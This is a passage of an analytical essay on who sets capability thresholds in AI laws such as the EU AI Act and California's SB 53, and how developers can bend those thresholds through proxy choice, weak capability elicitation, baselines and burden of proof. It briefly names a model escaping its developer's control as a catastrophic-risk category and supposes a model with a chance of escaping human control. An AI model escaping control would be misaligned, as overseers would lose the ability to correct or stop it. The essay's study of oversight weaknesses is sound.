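# Who sets the capability thresholds in AI regulation, and how their interests can bend them

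## What is a capability threshold in AI regulation, and who sets it?

A capability threshold is a rule that places extra requirements on a developer once its artificial intelligence model reaches a set level of ability. The developer or an outside tester measures, for example, how much the model helps a person trying to make a biological weapon. If the result is above the cutoff, the developer must take further steps, such as strengthening security or having the model reviewed before release. AI companies have written such rules into their safety policies since 2023, and legislators in the European Union and several American states have since based laws on them.

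Most of the heavy duties in these laws and policies apply only above a threshold, so where it is set determines who has those duties. Few people know enough to set it well, and many of them work for the companies it would bind. Others work for evaluators, rival firms or agencies that have their own stake in where it is set. Scholars use the term regulatory capture when an industry, through its own actions, steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Thresholds make this possible because changing a number or a test can free a company from a duty even though the duty remains in law.

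### Four kinds of threshold

A threshold is a cutoff for a measured quantity, with consequences for being on one side of it. AI rules use four kinds of threshold, often in combination.

The EU's AI Act sets a capability threshold for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model with "high impact capabilities" belongs to a stricter class, "with systemic risk". *Recital 111*, the explanatory paragraph behind that article, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The threshold therefore rises when a stronger model appears, so the same capabilities might qualify one year and not the next.

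A compute threshold is based on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. California's law on advanced AI, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs, according to AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

SB 53 also has a harm threshold, the size of harm at which a legal duty or power applies. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also be of a listed type: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human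 oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. Summaries often give the first figure as fifty deaths, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* does, but the statute also counts serious injuries. Because the definition concerns a risk, it can apply before anyone is hurt, and whoever applies it is making a forecast.

An eligibility threshold determines who a rule covers, or who may hold a right, licence or role. SB 53 applies its main duties only to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a model above the compute threshold and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers above the compute threshold must still publish a short report on each new model and report serious incidents, but the civil penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so the state cannot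 fine smaller ones under it.

### Why regulators use proxies

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of what a rule is meant to target. Compute is a proxy for capability, and revenue is a proxy for a company's ability to bear the burden of regulation.

The main reason for using compute is that a developer has to budget for it before training starts, while nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. Even then, according to Recital 111, the full range of those capabilities may become clearer only once the model is on the market. SB 53's instructions to the state agency that reviews the definitions come close to an official list of what makes a good proxy: a company should be able to tell before training whether the law will cover it, the determination should be simple, and people other than the developer should be able to verify it. Compute does well on the first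 two criteria and less well on verification, because the developer holds the exact records of a training run.

A proxy such as training compute can become a less accurate measure of its target over time. Article 51 mentions two causes, better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same compute, so a dangerous model can fall below the threshold, while cheaper hardware pushes unremarkable models above it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Brookings estimates that SB 53 currently covers roughly five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. California's legislators acknowledged in the statute's findings that models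 from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

Replacing one proxy with another changes who a law covers, even when its purpose stays the same. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act first identified the developers it covered by how much they spent on compute. Lawmakers agreed to replace that test with the $500 million revenue test, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). A laboratory with a lot of investors' money and very few sales could be covered under a spending test but not under a revenue test.

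### The parts of a threshold

A rule that fits on one line, such as "models above 10^25 FLOP", contains nine separate decisions, and somebody makes each of them.

Setting a capability threshold means choosing a quantity to regulate, then a proxy for it, then a cutoff. In the EU's AI Act, these are high-impact capability, cumulative training compute and 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Parliament and the Council, the EU's two legislative bodies, made all three choices when they passed the Act.

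The test procedure is the method for taking the measurement. For compute, it is a counting rule, and the choice of rule can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. A common rule of thumb puts the compute of a training run at six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a fragment of training text). Suppose a model has 500 billion parameters and trains on 30 trillion tokens. The run takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations, just under California's threshold. If the developer uses another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. SB 53 counts this total, because it includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications along with the original run.

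Testers have far more discretion when they measure a capability. They choose the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use, and whether to remove its trained refusal of dangerous requests. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show its full ability, and a model tested with little elicitation will look weaker than it is.

The developer, a public body or a third-party evaluator (an outside organisation that tests models or audits safety practices) may assess whether a model has reached a threshold. For the EU's compute threshold, the provider counts its own compute. Under *Article 52*, it must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will.

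The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. Above 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, the EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but if the arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated" the Commission rejects them and the model stays in the stricter class. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that a provider has to make this case from the model's capabilities. Most of the evidence about those capabilities is likely to come from the provider's own tests. Below the threshold, the Commission can still designate a model, but it has to make the case for doing so. The European Commission lists capability evaluations, number of users, scalability and access to tools among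 its criteria.

Exemptions remove some cases that a threshold would otherwise cover. SB 53 excludes from "catastrophic risk" any information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. To apply the exemption for public information, someone must compare a model's answers with everything a determined person could find in a library or online, and in practice the developer makes that comparison first.

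The two remaining parts of a threshold are the consequence of crossing it and the rule for revising it. In the EU, a company whose model crosses the threshold must test the model and assess and reduce its risks. None of the American statutes in the table below bars a company from releasing a model because it is too capable. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the EU's thresholds when they no longer reflect the state of the art, using a delegated act, a form of secondary law that Parliament or the Council can block. California's Department of Technology, by contrast, only sends the legislature a yearly recommendation.

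### The thresholds now in law

Four laws matter most at the end of 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments to New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The figures for New York come from the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July, according to Wilson Sonsini, and the figures for Illinois come from that act.

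| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Enacted September 2025 | Effective 1 January 2027 | Most provisions effective 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Compute line | Over 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Revenue line for the main duties | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
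| Harm line (single incident) | No figure in Article 51 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage | Same as California | Same as California |
| Who can change the compute line | Commission, by delegated act | Legislature; Department of Technology advises | Legislature; an office in the Department of Financial Services advises | Legislature; the state emergency management agency advises |
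| Who can contest or escape coverage | Provider can rebut, and carries the burden of proof | No rebuttal procedure | No rebuttal procedure; academic research at the state's universities is exempt | No rebuttal procedure |
| Who chooses the capability cutoffs | Act gives no test score; Commission can add benchmarks | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Who runs the capability tests | Provider; the Commission's AI Office can run its own | Developer | Developer | Developer |
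| Compulsory outside check | None routinely; AI Office can evaluate | None | None | Yearly audit by a firm the developer hires |
| Maximum civil penalty for the main duties | Fines under Article 101 | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The American columns repeat one another because the state laws do. Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, says the laws appear to be "an intentionally coordinated set" with shared scope and definitions. The companies took part in drafting the laws. New York added an oversight office, and Illinois added an audit. At the federal level, Crowell & Moring describe an executive order that sets up a voluntary regime for frontier models and specifies no compute figure, leaving that to the director of the National Security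 Agency.

### Who holds the capability decisions

The three state legislatures have fixed the compute, revenue and harm figures but left large frontier developers to define the capability thresholds. Each statute requires these developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", a company policy stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards. The field calls this a frontier safety framework. Among other topics, it must cover "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to tell whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the state's bill prescribes no particular standards and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage such risks.

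An imaginary company has $2 billion in revenue and has just trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Both figures exceed the legislature's thresholds, so the company has the full set of duties under SB 53. The legislature also tells it to consider the risk of "expert-level assistance" with biological weapons, but leaves the remaining choices to the company. The company decides what result, on which test, would count as expert-level, and how hard to try to elicit that result. Its staff run the test or hire someone to run it, then judge whether the safeguards are adequate. The company publishes a summary, from which it may redact trade secrets. It also decides how large a change makes an existing model "substantially modified", which triggers a new report. If it later breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can sue. If it set the cutoff too high in the first place, no clause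 obviously applies except a ban on materially false or misleading statements, which excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That seems right based on the text of the statute. Letting developers set the cutoffs still has some merit, since the developer knows the model best and a test score written into statute in 2025 might have been useless a year later. These reasons support making cutoffs easy to revise, but they don't settle whether the developer should be the one to revise them.

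Illinois goes furthest of the three towards outside checking. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit the law's most significant difference from the laws it was modelled on. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the audit concerns compliance with the section on frameworks and reports. An auditor can find that a company ignored its own cutoff, but the act does not require the auditor to judge whether the cutoff was sensible.

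In the EU, the provider also does the routine testing. Article 55, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires it to evaluate its model using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, and to attack the model to find weaknesses. But under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the AI Office can then run its own evaluation, and the Commission can demand access to the model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. None of the three states has given an agency that power.

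The European Commission set out the detailed rules in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Access can extend to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and to everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with the provider concerned or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert but does not choose one. However, the Commission relies on the provider's measurements until it has grounds to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office can step in when the documents it has obtained are insufficient, or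 when its scientific panel issues an alert about systemic risk.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on this model of regulation, in which companies implement and publish safety frameworks. It lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three state laws. Some New York legislators want the state to decide part of what those frameworks contain. Senate bill *S. 10456* (2026), which Senator Gounardes introduced in May, would order the state's new AI office to adopt minimum standards for company frameworks by 1 July 2028, and Senate bill *S. 10373* would add a third-party verifier. The minimum standards could cover the capability thresholds themselves, which no American state agency now sets.

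## How can a threshold be bent to favour its designer?

A company that writes its own capability threshold, or advises legislators on theirs, can gain in two ways. It may want a threshold above its own product's capabilities, so that it escapes the duties. Or it may want a threshold that burdens its rivals, even if it has to bear some of the burden itself. A company with the second aim might campaign for strict rules and then obey them, so its compliance is poor evidence about its motives.

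Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, have annual revenues of $10 billion and $600 million. Complying with a proposed rule would cost each about $30 million a year, which is 0.3% of Alder's revenue and 5% of Birch's. Alder's model crosses the threshold, so Alder can't be accused of exempting itself, but the rule still helps Alder because it burdens Birch more relative to its revenue.

An observer can look for the designer's aim by listing the products that would cross the threshold now and in a year or two, then estimating what crossing would cost each owner as a share of revenue. If Alder's model falls just short of the threshold while similar models cross it, self-exemption is the more likely explanation. If every model crosses it but the cost is significant only for Birch, the rule works as a burden on rivals. Alder's other requests are also evidence, because a company trying to burden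 smaller rivals has little reason to support an exemption for them, and a company trying to escape the rule has little reason to support a low threshold.

The timing of labs' warnings is weaker evidence of self-interest. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that big American labs are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, erode their commercial edge. That fits a wish to burden rivals, but more capable open models would increase both the competition and the danger, so a sincere lab might also start warning then.

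### What to measure, and where to put the cutoff

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, have models that answer virology questions equally well. Alder used 6 × 10^25 operations in training, and its model gets much of its ability from reasoning at length when someone uses it. Birch reached the same ability by training a larger model with 2 × 10^26 operations. If Alder persuades a legislature to regulate training compute above 10^26 operations, Birch has duties and Alder has none. Alder can do this without lying, by backing training compute, a respectable proxy for capability on which its own model scores low.

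A recent proposal shows how hard it is to judge such a choice from outside. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token of a text, so lower is better. He also proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could monitor AI behaviour better.

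David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, objected that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This makes each token easier to guess. Suppose two models each have an uncertainty of 1.5 units per word, measured on a logarithmic scale. A model that uses 1.2 tokens per word scores 1.25 per token, and one that uses 1.5 tokens per word scores 1.0. The second looks closer to the limit even though both are equally skilled. A naive limit on perplexity per token would therefore restrict Anthropic before OpenAI.

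I found no evidence that OpenAI chose the metric for this reason, and some evidence suggests otherwise. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanks the company for publishing its figures even though doing so put it at a real disadvantage. He also quotes a member of the evaluation group METR who considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Still, OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). It knows better than any legislator where a given limit would fall for its own models.

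That private knowledge matters even more for the cutoff. Suppose experts agree that a model becomes dangerous somewhere between 55 and 70 points on a virology exam but can't narrow the range. Alder's next model has scored 63 in private trials, so Alder argues for a cutoff of 65. That cutoff is as defensible as any other in the range, and only Alder knows the model's score. Alder would be much less open to suspicion if it had committed to a cutoff before testing the model.

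A developer can also keep a model under an unchanged cutoff by testing it weakly. Suppose a rule applies to any model that solves half of a set of hacking tasks, and Alder's model succeeds on each task in 20% of its attempts. With one attempt per task, it scores about 20%. With ten attempts, if each succeeds independently, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Both scores are accurate, but the second is more relevant because an attacker who can see whether an attack worked would keep trying. If the rule doesn't fix the number of attempts, Alder can report the first.

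### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Developers often assess marginal risk, the difference between the risk with their model and the risk under some baseline. This is usually sensible. As Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, the absolute risk of a rare catastrophe is very hard to quantify, while a comparison can be informative even when the underlying probabilities are uncertain. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also favours marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks. It adds the condition that developers state the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

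Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on the baseline. Suppose an attacker without AI succeeds 1% of the time, and each new model on the market adds one percentage point. A policy requires extra safeguards for any model that adds more than two points. If the baseline is the world before AI, the third model adds three points and needs the safeguards. If it is the best model already available, each new model adds only one point, so none ever needs them. After ten releases, the attacker succeeds 11% of the time, even though every developer has reported its results truthfully.

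*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each model can look incrementally safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. It found that developers' policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, describes the same choice between using a standard fixed at a point in time and assessing what each model adds.

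Williams and colleagues report that, by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's framework allowed it to reduce safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if it announced the change, judged that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, and stayed more protective than the rival. Anthropic's framework allowed a similar reduction and committed the company to press the US government for regulation. Meta's "critical" threshold applied only if a threat scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, that would exempt two equally dangerous models released on the same day, since neither would be necessary for the harm.

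The argument for such clauses is that a safeguard on one model does little good if an attacker can use another model without it. Williams and colleagues find several weaknesses in this argument. A company can't easily measure a rival's capabilities or see all its safeguards, and it has a competitive reason to underrate those safeguards. An attacker may not know which model is the most dangerous, or may combine two models with different strengths. Accidents, such as harmful medical advice, increase with the number of people who use a poorly protected model. If one model carries a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second like it could double the risk.

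Baselines that include competitors' models also let the least careful company set the standard for everyone else. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that if companies count models they *expect* competitors to release, each may behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will. European transport regulation uses a safer comparison. Its GAMAB principle requires a new system to introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art (described in Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*), so an airline could hardly justify lower standards by pointing to a competitor's worse safety record.

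The dispute is strongest over open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. It also concedes that a comparison on release day doesn't establish how much harm may follow, because users can later fine-tune the model and weaken its protections. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparing each open release with the previous one "a slippery slope".

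The drawback of a pre-AI baseline is that it can require a company to lock away an ability that anyone can already download. A comparison with rivals helps show whether one company's safeguard still does any good, while a pre-AI baseline shows how far total risk has risen. A company that reports only the comparison with rivals leaves out that rise in total risk. California's exemption for public information is stricter than some of the company clauses, since a developer cannot use it to point to a rival's chatbot.

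### The rules around the number

The burden of proof can decide whether a developer has duties, even when everyone accepts the measurement. Suppose Alder's tests show that its model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task by between 10 and 45 percentage points, and the cutoff is 30. Because the cutoff falls inside that range, the tests can't prove that the model is above or below it. Alder would therefore have duties if it had to prove that the model was below the cutoff, but not if the regulator had to prove that it was above. Alder would gain more from shifting the burden of proof to the regulator than from moving the cutoff a few points, and the change would attract less notice.

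An exemption for existing products can serve both of a designer's aims. Suppose a law applies only to models first released after 1 January. Alder releases its model in December and keeps improving it under the same name, so it stays exempt. Birch releases a weaker model in February and must comply in full. Legislators often have a fair reason for such exemptions, because companies could not have planned for a rule that did not exist, but that reason does not justify exempting later upgrades.

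Vague wording lets a company wait for the result before deciding whether it has crossed the threshold. If Alder's policy requires safeguards when a model gives novices "significant" help, its staff can run the trial, find a 25% improvement and conclude that 25% is not significant. Older industries leave less room for this. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every AI developer it assessed a score below 25% for defining risk tolerance in terms that outsiders can verify. Some discretion is unavoidable with a technology this new, and a vague policy may only reflect honest uncertainty, but outsiders can't tell when a company has broken such a policy.

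Finally, a designer can benefit from controlling when a threshold changes. Suppose Alder chairs the committee that revises the threshold, and the committee raises it from 65 to 75 a month before Alder releases a model that scores 70. The change exempts Alder's model, though the evidence may support the higher threshold. Alder can also benefit from leaving a threshold unchanged. If a fixed compute threshold covers more small companies every year, Alder can burden them by keeping a revision off the agenda.

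### A biased test without a lie

The designer still has an advantage even when every result is true and the regulator knows exactly what the designer is doing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves this with the example of a prosecutor who must report the full outcome of an investigation to a judge but may choose what to investigate. The example's numbers also apply to AI if the prosecutor is a developer who designs a safety test and the judge is a regulator.

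Assume that 30% of models are safe. The regulator and the designer both know this figure, but before testing neither knows which models are safe. The regulator approves a model if the test result makes it at least 50% likely to be safe. The designer wants approval whether or not the model is safe. It can choose any test, but the regulator knows how the test works, sees the true result and has no other evidence.

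Without a test the regulator approves nothing, because 30% is less than 50%. With a perfect test it approves 30 models in every 100. The designer can do better with a test that some unsafe models pass. It should let every safe model pass, because failing one would lose an approval and make a pass less convincing. Call the share of unsafe models that pass *u*. Among all models, 0.3 are safe and pass, while 0.7*u* are unsafe and pass. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model with a pass is safe is:

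P(safe | pass) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*u*)

The regulator approves a passing model if the probability that it is safe is at least 0.5. This requires 0.7*u* to be no more than 0.3, so *u*, the share of unsafe models that pass, can be at most 3/7. The designer chooses 3/7. The share of all models that pass is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, so the regulator approves 60 of every 100 models, and half of those are unsafe.

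Such a test could look ordinary. Suppose there are seven equally common dangerous abilities, and each unsafe model has exactly one of them. A test that checks for four of the seven passes every safe model and 3/7 of the unsafe ones. Each question is fair, but the test is biased because the designer left out three abilities.

If the regulator demands 90% confidence instead, the condition becomes 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*u*) ≥ 0.9. This gives *u* ≤ 1/21, or just under 5%, and the regulator approves about 33 models in every 100. When the designer picks the test and the regulator demands more than 30% confidence, the share approved is 0.3 divided by the confidence demanded. In the table, a correct decision means approving a safe model or rejecting an unsafe one.

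| Arrangement, per 100 models | Safe models approved | Unsafe models approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Designer picks the test, regulator demands 50% | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Designer picks the test, regulator demands 90% | 30 | 3.3 | 96.7 |
| Regulator picks a perfect test | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The first two rows have the same number of correct decisions. At the 50% standard, the designer's test results in twice as many approvals as a perfect test would, and leaves the regulator no better off than if it had rejected every model without testing.

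The 90% standard works only if the regulator sticks to it. A regulator that would privately settle for 50% will be tempted to approve a model that is 60% likely to be safe, and a designer who expects this will design for it. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if the receiver (here, the regulator) can commit in advance to the worst outcome for the sender (the designer) whenever any doubt remains, the sender has to provide full information. That rule would be too strict for AI. Suppose the best test anyone can build passes 95% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. A pass then makes a model about 80% likely to be safe, so even a 90% standard would block every model. A regulator that ran this test itself and accepted 80% would approve about 36 models in every 100, seven of them unsafe.

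The burden of proof changes the designer's incentives too. If the regulator must approve every model unless it is 90% sure that the model is unsafe, the designer's best test is one that reveals nothing. The regulator starts out 70% sure that each model is unsafe, learns nothing from the test, and so must approve all 100.

These results depend less on the assumption that reporting is honest than on the assumption that the regulator has no other evidence. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* drops the honesty assumption. In its example, a political leader sometimes controls what a central bank reports, and the firm that receives the report can't tell when this has happened. But Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who may lie gains no more than the honest sender in their model, as long as the receiver is rational and knows the game. By contrast, a regulator that checked for just one of the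 three missing abilities would catch 10 of the 30 unsafe models that passed.

The sharp cutoff also matters. In a lobbying example where a politician can choose any point on a continuous scale, Kamenica and Gentzkow find that a lobbyist generally does best with either a fully revealing study or none. They note that this is hard to square with the evidence that industry-funded studies tend to favour the industry, and suggest that the audience may not be fully rational or that lobbyists may distort results afterwards. So although the model shows that bias can arise without dishonesty, real companies may still be dishonest.

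### Thresholds that fail by themselves

A threshold can also fail when its designer had nothing to gain. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. As people work to improve the number, it becomes a worse guide to what it was meant to measure. Gasser and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI's Measurement Trap* that AI companies now organise entire development pipelines around standardised tests, benchmarks and safety audits.

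Companies can adapt their products to escape a threshold, as Nvidia did under the US export rules for AI chips. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified two of its leading chips to comply and sold the new versions there until the department announced a ban on those too a year later. The department sold no chips and had no reason to leave the gap. A perplexity limit could fail in the same way. According to The Rupture Brief, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan warned that if developers cap only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, they will expand reinforcement learning instead. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same pretraining score, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

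Sometimes a threshold fails without anybody gaming it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the research institute LawAI, uses the term "governance misspecification" for a legal rule that relies unsuccessfully on a proxy. It starts with the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's imaginary rule against vehicles in a park. The rule is overinclusive if its purpose is to protect visitors from diesel fumes, because it bans many vehicles that emit none. It is underinclusive if its purpose is to stop loud music, because most loudspeakers aren't in vehicles.

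Technical change alone made an older set of export controls ineffective. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers got faster, the government raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and, after several more changes, 85,000 million in 2000. By then anyone could link cheap machines into a cluster more powerful than most supercomputers. The measure stayed in force until 2006, although it had lost any significant relation to the purpose of the controls. Faster foreign computers explain the increases well enough, although an observer who looked only at who benefited might have suspected American computer makers of bending the threshold, since they gained from each increase.

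A threshold that favours its designer does not prove that the designer bent it. It helps to know whether the designer had private measurements when it proposed the threshold, and whether it rejected an alternative that would have covered its own product. Honest mistakes should sometimes hurt the designer, so a series of choices that all help it is hard to attribute to chance.

Even honest mistakes may be corrected unevenly, with rules that are too broad fixed sooner than rules that are too narrow. In 2011 Nevada defined "autonomous vehicle" so broadly that its law covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. Commentators noticed soon afterwards, and the legislature replaced the law rather than effectively ban most new models. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was too narrow. It imposed royalties on digital recording equipment but left out recordings stored on computer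 hard drives, so it didn't cover an early MP3 player. The record industry sued and lost, and the act was obsolete within six years. Companies caught by an overly broad rule complain immediately, but when a rule misses a dangerous AI model, its developer has no reason to complain and the people at risk may not know that they do.

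## What does research on regulatory capture show?

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and that the rules mainly serve its interests. A company that could gain or lose millions from a rule will hire lobbyists, fund campaigns and study the details, but voters won't, because the rule costs each of them very little. One of Stigler's examples was the quota system that limited American imports of foreign oil. He estimated that it cost at least $5 billion a year, which was about $25 per American at the time, too little for most people to study oil policy.

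Stigler also asked why the oil industry didn't simply request cash. He answered that a subsidy attracts new companies, which then take a share of it. He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to try to control who may enter its market.

### A weight limit that suited the railroads

Stigler tested his theory on a threshold, the weight limit that every American state had set for trucks by the early 1930s. Trucks were then taking short-distance freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. The number of stations a truck serves doesn't change the damage it does to the road, so concern for the roads can't explain the difference.

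Stigler then compared the limits in 48 states. Four-wheel trucks could be heavier where farms had more trucks, where more of the highways had a good surface, and where railroads carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. The limit was about 2,900 pounds higher for each extra 100 miles in the average rail journey. Together the three factors accounted for half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. But only the length of rail journeys measures the railroads' interest, and the quality of the roads is a public reason for a weight limit. The comparison therefore suggests that several interests influenced the limits, and doesn't show that the railroads set them.

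Applied to AI, Stigler's theory predicts a threshold whose duties established companies can afford and newcomers can't. But in his own data on oil import quotas, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8%. Stigler attributed this to small firms having more influence in politics than in the market. His theory would therefore fit either an exemption for AI companies with less than $500 million in revenue or a rule with no exemption, so it doesn't help much in interpreting either outcome.

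### Competing interests and hidden information

Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) turned Stigler's argument into a formal model. He found that the costs of using the political process limit what even the winning group can gain.

Suppose a legislator can set the cutoff on a virology exam at 55, 60, 65 or 70 points, and developers want it as high as possible. Raising it from 55 to 60 wins ten units of political support from developers and loses two from worried voters. Raising it from 60 to 65 wins six and loses five. Raising it from 65 to 70 wins three and loses nine, so the legislator stops at 65. If an accident then doubles the voters' anger, the losses become four, ten and eighteen, and the legislator's best choice falls to 60.

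On this view, a threshold will be a compromise that moves when one side becomes better organised or more alarmed. That is plausible, but an honest official might choose the same number as a midpoint between disagreeing experts. Peltzman later took a less absolute view than Stigler, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He pointed out that rules can improve health or safety and still favour large firms. Big drug companies, for example, can more easily afford to prove that a medicine works than small ones can.

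*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) added the problem of private information. In its model, an agency may learn something about a regulated firm that the legislature doesn't know, and the firm may benefit if the agency keeps quiet. Suppose an agency's testers find that a developer's model is above the cutoff, which would cost the developer $30 million a year. The developer would be willing to spend up to that much each year, perhaps on future jobs for the officials, to keep the result hidden.

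In the model, the legislature does best by reducing what the firm has at stake. If the duties just above the cutoff cost only $5 million a year, silence is worth much less to the firm. But AI models just above the cutoff then have weaker safeguards.

Laffont and Tirole also found that the group willing to pay most doesn't automatically win, and that a group has more power when it benefits from the legislature's ignorance. For an AI threshold, this suggests companies will have most influence over the parts outsiders can't observe, such as how hard testers tried to elicit a dangerous ability. They should have less influence over whether their revenue exceeds $500 million, which accountants can check.

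### Sincere allies and shared assumptions

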